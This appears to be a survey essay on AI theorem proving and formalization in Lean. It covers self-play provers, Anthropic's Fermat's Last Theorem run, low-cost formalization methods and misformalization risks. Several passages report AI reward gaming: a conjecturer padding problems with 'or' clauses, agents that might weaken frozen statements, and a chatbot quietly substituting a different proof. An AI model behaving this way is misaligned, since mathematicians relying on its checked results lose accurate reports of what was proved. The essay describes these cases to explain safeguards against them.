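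Goedel-Prover (2025) used a similar method. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the developers translated a large collection of problems and then trained a series of provers, each of which learned from the proofs its predecessors had found.

Translation errors make some of this material unusable. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 5,000 statements from Goedel-Prover's collection for translation errors that made them impossible to prove. They discarded about a third of the statements.

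According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), DeepSeek's next prover addresses the shortage of medium-difficulty problems by breaking hard theorems into subgoals, which it proves separately and also uses as practice problems. In a second stage of training, the developers combined the formal proofs with ordinary-language reasoning from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. So even where the formal proofs are machine-made, the prover learns from a model trained on a great deal of human writing.

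Scores rose quickly in these years. Kripner and Straka report in *NanoProof* (2026) that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each, and that Seed-Prover solved 99.6%. Better starting models account for some of the improvement, and familiarity with the problems may account for some too. In *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), Cohen and Giunchiglia systematically altered the miniF2F statements, and every prover they tested did worse on the altered versions.

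The same alteration technique can produce training data. Cohen and Giunchiglia made variants of existing formal statements and had their own model write the proofs, without requiring Lean to check every one. On the altered benchmark, their 4-billion-parameter model matched the 32-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2.

### One model invents problems for another

A fixed collection eventually runs out of problems at the right difficulty. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) addressed this by giving a language model two roles: a conjecturer that invents new statements related to existing ones, and a prover that tries to prove them. The conjecturer trains on its statements that the prover could only just prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves. This is closer to AlphaZero's self-play than choosing from a fixed list is, although the two roles cooperate instead of competing.

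STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of machine-translated problems. The best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.1%. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it also solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test set, but only 8 of 644 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition. STP started with a pretrained language model and existing formal statements.

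In principle, such a system could keep improving forever. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which it would. They picture all theorems as points in an infinite network and link two theorems if any prover would have nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves at random from theorems the prover knows to linked ones. The main condition is that at least some fixed share of the links from any finite set of theorems must lead out of the set. If this holds and training on a sample of theorems makes the prover good at similar ones, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

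The result does not guarantee that the theorems will be worth having. A prover could meet the condition by learning longer and longer arithmetic problems. It is also unclear whether real provers satisfy the assumptions, and experiments have had problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when its starting statements are varied.

Bailey and colleagues investigated why self-play stalls in long runs. They started from the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and 3,323 machine-translated problems. For each unsolved problem, a conjecturer wrote a simpler, related one, and the prover made eight attempts at it. If the prover succeeded in a share s of its attempts, the conjecturer's reward was

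(1 − s) × g,

where g is a score between 0 and 1 from a third copy of the model, called the guide. The reward was 0 if the prover never succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. For example, a problem solved in two of eight attempts with a guide score of 0.8 would earn 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The guide judged whether the new problem was relevant to the unsolved one and clearly stated.

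Without the guide, the conjecturer earned rewards for problems that were difficult but taught the prover little. It made them difficult by joining conclusions with "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually took this form, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The prover had more solvable problems to train on than it had with the guide, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

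Self-play with the guide solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning alone never solved. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the small model had also solved more of the 3,323 problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, because it had practised on those same problems more than 200 times.

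In another variation, the conjecturer invented problems without the guide and without seeing the unsolved problems, and the prover did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers instead stopped training the conjecturer, as in AlphaProof's test-time training, the prover did better but soon exhausted the kinds of problem the conjecturer could write.

People still influenced how the guide judged problems. The researchers repeatedly read the problems it accepted, looked for flaws and rewrote its instructions to penalize them.

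### Starting from the axioms

These provers all began with a model trained on human text. Poesia and colleagues instead started the language model in their system, Minimo, with random settings. They supplied only the axioms of a small area of mathematics and a program for carrying out valid proof steps. They ran separate experiments in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies"), arithmetic and group theory.

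An untrained model produces gibberish, so a program allows the model to write only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. In each of five rounds, Minimo wrote 200 conjectures and searched for proofs. At first it could prove only 10–20% of them. To learn from the failed searches too, it collected any other facts it had proved along the way and trained on those proofs as if the facts had been its goals. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can turn up a proof of 2 + 1 = 3. Without this extra training, Minimo's conjectures stayed easy.

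As Minimo trained, its longest proofs of its own conjectures grew from 5 to 11 steps in logic, from 4 to 9 in group theory and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. It also got better at problems people had chosen, which it had never trained on: 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of a game that teaches Lean. In arithmetic, only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction.

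That is still very far from an Olympiad problem. Poesia and colleagues say the main obstacle was that Minimo could not build a library, so it started every proof from the axioms. A proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them. Minimo also had no new concepts for stating deeper conjectures, so it mostly made conjectures harder by making them longer. The group theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity element, so both sides of the second equation equal e.

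In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) added a growing library of theorems. Their agent works only in propositional logic and starts with three axioms and one rule, which derives Y from X and "X implies Y". At each step it can write down an axiom or apply the rule, so even "A implies A" takes five steps. After each generation of training, the agent adds to the library theorems that are general and that it has trouble proving again. It can then use each of them in a single step.

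After six generations this library contained 38 theorems, and the agent had proved nine of 30 textbook problems (30%). GPT-5 solved about 23% with one attempt per problem when it had to use the same axioms and rule, and it did better when the researchers gave it the agent's 38 theorems. So a machine can discover useful lemmas without human examples, at least in a very simple setting. Propositional logic has no numbers, sets or functions, and a truth table can settle any of its formulas. Ota and colleagues leave the question of whether the method scales to richer mathematics for future work.

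### General-purpose models in a loop with Lean

By 2026, the strongest results no longer required a specially trained prover. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes several systems that give a general-purpose language model access to Lean without further training, and finds them competitive with specialized provers.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The most elaborate system, which could call on AlphaProof, solved nine of 353. The researchers then gave those nine to a simple agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Lean code and revised it using error messages. The simple agent also solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. The test favoured the elaborate system because it included only problems that system had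 already solved.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *h1* with a simple loop that lets a model edit a proof, search mathlib and read Lean's responses. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general-purpose model, matched AlphaProof's score of 50 for an estimated cost of under 30 cents per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. It also solved 90 of 100 algebra problems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam or beyond, while the best published result from Leanstral 1.5, a specialized prover, was 34.

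These models may still need human formal proofs. OpenAI and Google do not publish an itemized list of their models' training data. Mathlib is public, and the AlphaProof team had to remove Lean code from the text it used for pretraining, so a model trained on a broad sample of public code has probably been trained on many human Lean proofs. The developers may also have used Lean to grade the models' attempts during training. The results do show that someone with a good general-purpose model no longer needs to collect human proofs and train a separate prover on them.

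### What nobody has taken away

NanoProof is a small prover whose training data is fully published, which makes it easier to see what it learned from. Kripner and Straka trained it on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. Next, it attempted to prove 96,967 machine-translated statements and learned from the proofs it found. It solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts each, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

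Kripner and Straka think a model needs human proofs at the start, because it must be able to write valid and varied tactics before it can learn from its successes. They lacked the computing power to test this by training a model without human proofs. Adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub before the mathlib stage brought no improvement. This suggests that a prover needs enough human Lean to get started but gains little from more, though the evidence is weak because it comes from one small model.

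No study from the past year seems to have trained a strong prover without mathlib's proofs and measured how much worse it performed. The argument that human proofs matter less and less therefore rests on their shrinking share of the training data and on the success of models that get no extra training in Lean. The argument is good, but it does not show that a strong prover could start without any human proofs.

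There is clearer evidence that provers need ordinary human text. Every strong prover whose training is public began with a model trained on large amounts of it, and systems trained without it have produced only short proofs in elementary domains. The competition problems that models translate into formal statements also come from human text, and the models that do the translating, propose subgoals and judge conjectures were trained on it too.

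The library matters during the proof as well as in training. Provers can generate their own lemmas, but often only for the problem at hand. According to *DreamProver* (2026), Seed-Prover collects lemmas while it works on a problem but does not keep them for the next one. By contrast, Moalla and colleagues built a loop in which a model can look up any theorem in mathlib, and they found such search tools valuable in their experiments. Taking mathlib away would remove both these theorems and the definitions that the benchmark problems use.

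## What is left for people when AI formalizes a whole proof?

Formalizing a theorem from a paper means translating both its statement and its proof. AlphaProof's autoformalizer translated only statements, and AlphaProof then searched for its own proofs. A system that formalizes a whole proof starts from a human-written argument, translates each step into Lean and fills in what the text leaves out. *LeanSide* (2026) notes that most research has concentrated on statements, and that translating proofs raises the further question of whether the formal proof keeps the content and organization of the original. If a system replaces a wrong step with a different argument, Lean confirms the theorem, but the paper still contains the mistake.

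In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that large language models could translate about a quarter of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle. The models translated only the problem statements, not proofs. By January 2026 Josef Urban had reported that a single coding agent wrote about 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks (cited in Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). Meta's Atlas project followed in May, and *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes it as formalizing mathematical texts at scale. On September 4 Anthropic announced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also published a day-by-day record of the work, from which we can list what people contributed.

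### Why the first attempts failed

Fermat's Last Theorem was the only theorem not yet formalized on Wiedijk's list of 100, a formalization benchmark about 20 years old. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on it. The model was a general-purpose internal one that Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1.

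Several attempts failed. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab where Peng works, adds that they duplicated work. Excluding boilerplate, about 7% of the lines in the final proof come from these attempts. The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with Shuze Chen and others.

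Prove2Me stores each theorem as a "card" containing a description in ordinary language and a Lean statement that ends in `sorry`, and it keeps proofs in separate files. As with a blueprint, work on a theorem can start before the lemmas it uses are proved. An agent imports the lemmas' statements and proves the theorem from them. Chen and colleagues call such a conditional proof a proof-sketch. Once other agents prove the lemmas, the platform marks the theorem as proved too.

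Nobody can edit a card after publishing it. If its statement is false, an agent can submit a disproof, and someone then has to post a corrected version. While agents were formalizing a theorem about hypercubes, one agent built on a statement that a second agent disproved. The first agent then posted a new version with the missing boundary condition.

The design helped with the Fermat project in three ways:

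- *Keeping track.* The cards and their links form a dependency graph. An agent that no longer remembers the project can look up which statements are still open and pick one.
- *Avoiding recompilation.* In an ordinary Lean project, changing a proof makes Lean recompile every file that depends on it. On Prove2Me a proof depends only on the statements it imports, so agents can work in parallel without waiting for each other.
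- *Finding earlier results.* Agents can search the descriptions before they state a lemma that already exists.

DAPLab takes the result as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. That may be right, but the lab is judging its own platform. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same model attempts the same theorem with and without Prove2Me. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies cannot separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

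### August 7 to 17

The agents followed the strategy of the original proof. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some large prime p. These numbers define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve. Work by Barry Mazur shows that certain symmetries attached to this curve do not split into simpler parts. Andrew Wiles's argument, completed with Richard Taylor, shows that the curve comes from a modular form, a function with very many symmetries. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of a particular kind, but no such form exists, so the supposed solution cannot exist either.

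Dozens of Claude agents worked on the parts at once. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records about 2,100 proved theorems on the second day and more than 10,000 on the sixth. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of August 11 their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, but they finished it that evening. Five days later an agent needed a little over two hours for a step estimated to take weeks, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

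At 10 p.m. on August 17 an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything above it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files and about 13 million lines of Lean. The agents had produced about six billion tokens of output, or about 460 per line. A line of Lean is much shorter than that, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, failed attempts and reviews.

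Agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day one agent approved a lemma that relied on cancelling a number r to get from r·f = r·g to f = g. Another agent objected because cancelling can fail for the objects in that lemma, much as it fails on a twelve-hour clock, where 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both give 2 o'clock. The first agent rechecked its argument and found the mistake.

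These reviews saved the agents from working on statements that had no proof. Trust in the theorem doesn't depend on them, because Lean would have rejected any proof of a false lemma. The reviews were fallible, since the agent in this example had already approved the lemma once.

### An audit of the human input

During the run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the statement of the goal. In Lean it can be as short as this:

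```
theorem fermat_last_theorem (x y z n : ℕ)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) (hn : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by
  sorry
```

They also offered encouragement and occasional remarks on priorities. Anthropic quotes Peng as saying "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Such remarks require some knowledge of the proof but contain none of its steps. The decision to change platforms after the failed attempts probably helped more than any of these remarks.

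Most of the human work came earlier:

| What people had written | What the agents took from it |
|---|---|
| An exposition of the proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor (1995), and the research behind it | The strategy and the main intermediate theorems |
| Mathlib | Basic definitions and theorems |
| The Imperial College blueprint from Buzzard's project | The opening reduction |
| Lean code from Buzzard's project and from flt-regular, an earlier formalization of a special case | 106 files, which the agents adapted |
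| Prove2Me | The dependency graph, search and checking of single proofs |

Mathlib is by far the largest piece of human-written Lean here. Its statistics page listed 137,019 definitions and 772 contributors in late September, according to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026).

The 106 adapted files make up less than 0.2% of the project's 60,474 files, but some of them deal with a central technique of Wiles and Taylor's argument. The special case also mattered because, as Buzzard explains on Xena, the main argument in Anthropic's proof works only for primes from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes are all "regular", a condition from number theory under which four people had already formalized Fermat's Last Theorem.

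Claude could probably have written these files itself, given how many others it wrote, but the run gives no similar reason to think it could have managed without the literature. Its agents did make mathematical decisions. They worked out which special cases of the big theorems were enough, and when they got stuck on one route through part of Mazur's argument, they found an algebraic way around it. But unlike Wiles, they always knew that a proof existed and what its main steps were.

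### Checking 13 million lines

Prove2Me checks one proof at a time, assuming the statements that the proof imports. This alone does not exclude a circle in which theorem A relies on B and B relies on A. Shortly after the final card changed to "proved", a Claude agent told the team that the honest description for now was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Anthropic describes what came next:

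1. The following morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
2. A day later it built them as a single Lean project. The build fails if a `sorry` remains or if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond the standard three.
3. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches a reference file that imports only mathlib, and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel.
4. The external kernel nanoda accepted every declaration. The team had patched it for speed without changing its rules.

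Xena reports that Buzzard, who is outside the company, compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and the proof passed. Compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling mathlib.

The single project also derives mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's. Even if an agent chose a strange definition of a modular curve partway through, the proof still ends in a statement about whole numbers, which anyone can read in a minute. The statements of most research theorems involve specialized objects, so somebody has to read the definitions of those objects as well.

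### Projects with more people in them

Later formalizations on this scale have involved people more. On October 26 the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the groups from which all other finite groups are built. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

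The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematical contributions. One is Bhavik Mehta, who had also worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The team gave the agents an initial blueprint. It found a problem in a published argument for one of the main intermediate theorems and had to take a different route. So formalizing an existing proof can still require new mathematics, although the website does not make clear how much of the new route came from people rather than the agents.

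A week later, Axiom released a formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. The formalization has about 16 million lines, according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. People had spent two decades organizing the source text before any agent worked on it.

### Lines per day

The older projects were slower by several orders of magnitude. *FormaTheoria* (2026) gives the figures for the odd-order theorem and the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The last column is the output of the whole team per calendar day:

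| Project | Lines | Duration | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-order theorem | 150,000 | 6 years | 70 |
| Flyspeck | 500,000 | 11 years | 120 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 90,000 | 18 months | 160 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | 1.2 million |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 24 days | 1.8 million |

By this measure the Fermat agents were about 10,000 times as fast as the people who worked on Flyspeck. Padding explains little of the gap. A program generated about 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof as boilerplate, and roughly a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Without the boilerplate and the copies, there would still be nearly 8 million lines, or about 700,000 a day.

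The bigger problem with counting lines is that longer proofs count for more. People formalizing by hand try to keep proofs short because they have to write and maintain them, but agents have less reason to. Pages of source text are a better unit, since the agents cannot inflate them. Flyspeck took nearly 17 working days per page. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Scott Armstrong reports using agents to formalize a 145-page paper in about 36 hours, or about 15 minutes per page. This comparison is still rough, because pages differ in how much they leave to the reader and Flyspeck's total includes more than formalizing the text.

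### Formalization on a subscription

Armstrong and collaborators formalized seven results within two or three weeks, including the one in Armstrong's paper, with ordinary Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions. The recommended plans cost $200 each, and Armstrong has several, as well as a server with many processors.

The method is mostly delegation. Armstrong puts the relevant papers in a folder and tells a main agent which theorem to formalize. If there are several proofs, agents compare them, choose the most convenient one and write a blueprint. The main agent then has the key statements written in Lean and "frozen" so that no agent can change them later, since an agent stuck on a theorem could otherwise make it easier. Up to twelve agents write the proofs. The cheap ones get about 80% right, by Armstrong's estimate, and more capable ones fix the rest.

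Armstrong insists that this is easy and that colleagues mistake the claim for modesty. A beginner might find it harder, since Armstrong had already formalized a substantial theory with Julia Kempe in the spring and knows the mathematics well enough to notice when something looks wrong.

Prove2Me is meant for people with less experience of Lean. Anyone can propose a project, or "mission", and become its captain. The captain's agent drafts the goal, the definitions it needs and the main lemmas, and the captain must confirm each statement individually before the mission starts. To help captains who cannot read Lean, a second agent translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original text, and the captain compares the translation with the original. Agents may add any number of further lemmas without human review.

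Chen and colleagues report that six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for making repeated choices under uncertainty) in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. The two subscriptions cost about $400. A few months earlier, Gloeckle and colleagues had estimated $100,000 for their 130,000-line formalization of a different textbook. The two prices are not really comparable, because the first is a flat monthly rate and the second a charge for actual use, and the models also differed. Still, formalizing a textbook can now cost hundreds of dollars, so it no longer requires a company's budget.

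In another small experiment, researchers at Anthropic used three personal Claude Max plans and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes (for example, 21 = 3 + 7 + 11). The experiment shows that consumer plans provide enough computing to formalize a major theorem, but not how a mathematician unfamiliar with these tools would have fared.

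### What the November guide asks of a mathematician

Liehr and colleagues wrote their guide, dated November 20, 2026, for that mathematician. The reader installs Lean, learns to read statements in it, gives a coding agent a basic set of prompts, and checks that the agent has formalized the right theorem. A companion tutorial, Muñoz-Lahoz's *Autoformalize your Math*, is for readers without any background in computing. It begins with how to use a terminal, and Muñoz-Lahoz warns that anyone who knows some computer science will find most chapters "offensively easy".

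The guide's most important advice is to learn to read Lean even if one never writes a proof in it. One of its examples is the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means:

```
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The part of the statement before the last colon lists two real numbers and the assumptions that neither is negative, and the conclusion comes after the colon. If an agent left out the assumptions, `ha` and `hb`, the claim would be false, since a = b = −1 gives 1 ≤ −1, and the agent would get stuck. But if it wrote ℕ, the natural numbers, in place of ℝ, the statement would be true and Lean would accept a proof, though the author would then have a proof for natural numbers only.

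The group practised with a game in which a language model produced two Lean versions of a theorem, one correct and one with a subtle error that the players had to find. Taylor (2026) recalls in *Lean for the working mathematician* that after about ten hours of classes, they could check the formalizations of their own papers with confidence. More than a dozen of Taylor's colleagues in the same field have now formalized papers. Liehr had no experience with Lean before March 2026 and has since produced several million lines of it with AI.

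Taylor also uses formalization while a paper is still in progress. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely independent parts that must fit together at the end. Checking each part as it is finished makes it safer to try something ambitious in the next. For this work, Taylor often guides the definitions and statements and leaves the proofs to the model, an approach Taylor calls semi-autoformalization.

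The guide's basic prompts are for papers under 150 pages that are self-contained apart from what mathlib provides. Many authors will find the second condition harder to meet, because even a 20-page paper may cite a theorem that is missing from mathlib and has a 200-page proof. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) found, for instance, that numerical analysis was sparsely represented in the formal libraries it surveyed.

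A new benchmark also suggests that missing background is the main difficulty. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) collects 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians with experience in Lean wrote and checked the formal statements, and AI agents had to translate the informal proofs. An agent's success depended less on the field of mathematics than on its ability to build the definitions and lemmas that the library lacked. The Fermat run shows that agents can do this on a huge scale, but it used dozens of agents and six billion tokens.

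Even when the agents finish, the author has work to do. In *Paper2Lean*, Liang (2026) tested an automatic system on 20 optimization research papers. All 20 projects compiled with no `sorry`. People then reviewed them and fixed places where the Lean code did not match the paper's meaning, and only the corrected versions went into the published collection. Not everyone takes this step. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and in mid-November Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically run the recommended tests on that code.

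## How can a checked proof prove the wrong statement?

Lean code can pass every mechanical test and still leave a paper's claim unproved, if the formal statement says something else. Buzzard's example on Xena is a slightly wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem. With the variables renamed, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

This statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version also assumes that x, y and z are positive.

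A misformalization is a formal statement or definition that does not mean what its author or reader thinks it means. A mistake that makes the statement false is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake is more dangerous when it leaves the statement true but easier to prove than the intended one.

### Mistakes that make a theorem easier

A checked proof can prove the wrong statement if the statement uses the wrong kind of number. For example, √2 is irrational, which means that no fraction squared equals 2. If someone formalizing this writes ℕ instead of ℚ, the rational numbers, they prove only that no whole number squared equals 2, which is obvious because 1² = 1 and 2² = 4.

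A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other can be proved, but it applies to nothing. Suppose a theorem assumes that f is a strictly increasing function from the natural numbers to the natural numbers and that f(10) = 9. No such function exists, since f(0), f(1), …, f(10) would have to be eleven different numbers from 0 to 9. Any conclusion about f therefore follows, and Lean accepts a proof of it. Here the two assumptions appear side by side, but in the formalization of a research paper they may come from definitions in different files.

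Lean's conventions can also mislead. A Lean function returns a value for every input of the right type, so Lean assigns values to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. Dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. This saves people from proving that a denominator isn't zero every time they write a fraction, but it also makes the following provable:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
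```

On paper, no number has the reciprocal 0. In Lean, 0 does.

A definition can miss its concept by a single case:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ a : ℕ, a ∣ p → a = 1 ∨ a = p
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", so p is prime under this definition if every number that divides it is either 1 or p itself. This makes 1 a prime, although the wording sounds like the usual definition. The blueprint for Euclid's theorem contained a false lemma, that every whole number n ≥ 1 has a prime factor. With `IsPrime`, the lemma becomes trivial to prove because 1 divides every number.

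A formal theorem can be correct but weaker than the one in the paper. For example, Lean code that proves Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 4 does not verify a paper that claims to prove it for every n > 2.

### How often translations go wrong

The best measurements are for competition problems, where AlphaProof's translator was wrong more than a third of the time. Bailey and colleagues discarded about a third of the machine-translated statements they checked. Their filter was not designed to catch errors that made a statement easier to prove, so the full error rate may well have been higher.

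For advanced mathematics, the evidence is mostly individual reports. Meta's Atlas project announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the result. Meta had claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry folder, where the system had proved about 60% of the book, and found that this part was exactly what mathlib already contained. Other AI systems had done most of the checking of whether the Lean statements matched the textbooks.

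These users picked particular books, so their findings are not an error rate for the whole project. All the figures also come from models older than those mathematicians were using by autumn 2026, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for the newer models.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

Checking a statement takes much longer when mathlib lacks the concepts it uses. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures repository collects open problems stated in Lean. By November 2026, for example, someone had proposed adding the Hodge conjecture, which says roughly that certain features of a geometric shape defined by polynomials come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. According to Xena, the statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib. One missing concept was the cycle class map, which assigns to each smaller shape the feature it produces. A mistake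 in this code could turn the conjecture into a much easier statement, which an AI system might then prove instead.

Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. The file that contains it imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines affect what the statement means, because they contain the definitions. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families. Most of these groups are not in mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully.

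Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The reasoning is that if the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and Axiom's agents could not have proved it. But this argument only rules out omissions. If the list contained an extra group, or if one definition were loose enough to fit groups it should exclude, the claim would still be true and might be easier to prove. An open problem like the Hodge conjecture has no proof to provide this kind of evidence.

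### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased internal model. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that the papers form 372 families of related results. Among other things, they claim to prove the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and to show that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colors. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. It mentions Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more.

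The number of papers that came with Lean code is not entirely clear. Xena puts it at around 45% of the 722 papers, which would be about 325, but also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40%. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), from the French news site Actu Alt Plus, reported 162 verified manuscripts two days after the release. These figures may count different things. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, marks Lean code by family, and 162 of its 372 families would be 44%, so the 162 might count families and the 290 individual papers.

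The Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems does not state the main theorem of the paper. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, which compares a number called the multiplicity for two related rings. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that already an impressive achievement and stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the full conjecture. He suspects that the company published some formalizations before they were complete. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) said they believed the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

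Even where the code states the main theorem, it may prove it differently. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that many of the informal and formal versions in the release diverge in subtle or significant ways. Readers can therefore learn little from the presence of Lean code until someone has compared the two versions. Results without Lean code still have more room for error. According to the release's documentation, some unformalized results "could have issues", and a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

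### Navier–Stokes: a verified theorem and an unverified paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smoothness can break down, together with a Lean version. People have questioned whether the proof addresses the intended problem and, separately, whether the Lean version supports the written proof.

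*Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) points out that the Lean theorem is about *forced* breakdown. An outside force acts on the fluid, so the theorem does not settle what a fluid does without one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The loophole is presumably the force, which the official wording of the problem allows in a counterexample. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the problem was meant to cover.

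Bastounis and colleagues raise the other issue. They begin with a simple experiment in which they gave a chatbot a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization. This established the theorem, even though the proof they had submitted was wrong. If a system's only goal is a proof that Lean accepts, replacing a faulty argument with one that works serves that goal.

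They then found two places where OpenAI's Lean proof departs from its paper. The first is an estimate for the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F, where N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code needs m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. In both, F is a sum of waves, one for every pair of whole numbers k. Solving the equation can make the wave for k larger by a factor of about |k|. With four extra derivatives, the terms still shrink like 1/|k|³, and with five they shrink like 1/|k|⁴. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the paper's sharper estimate seems correct. The Lean proof's weaker estimate uses a fifth derivative, which always exists because F has derivatives of every order.

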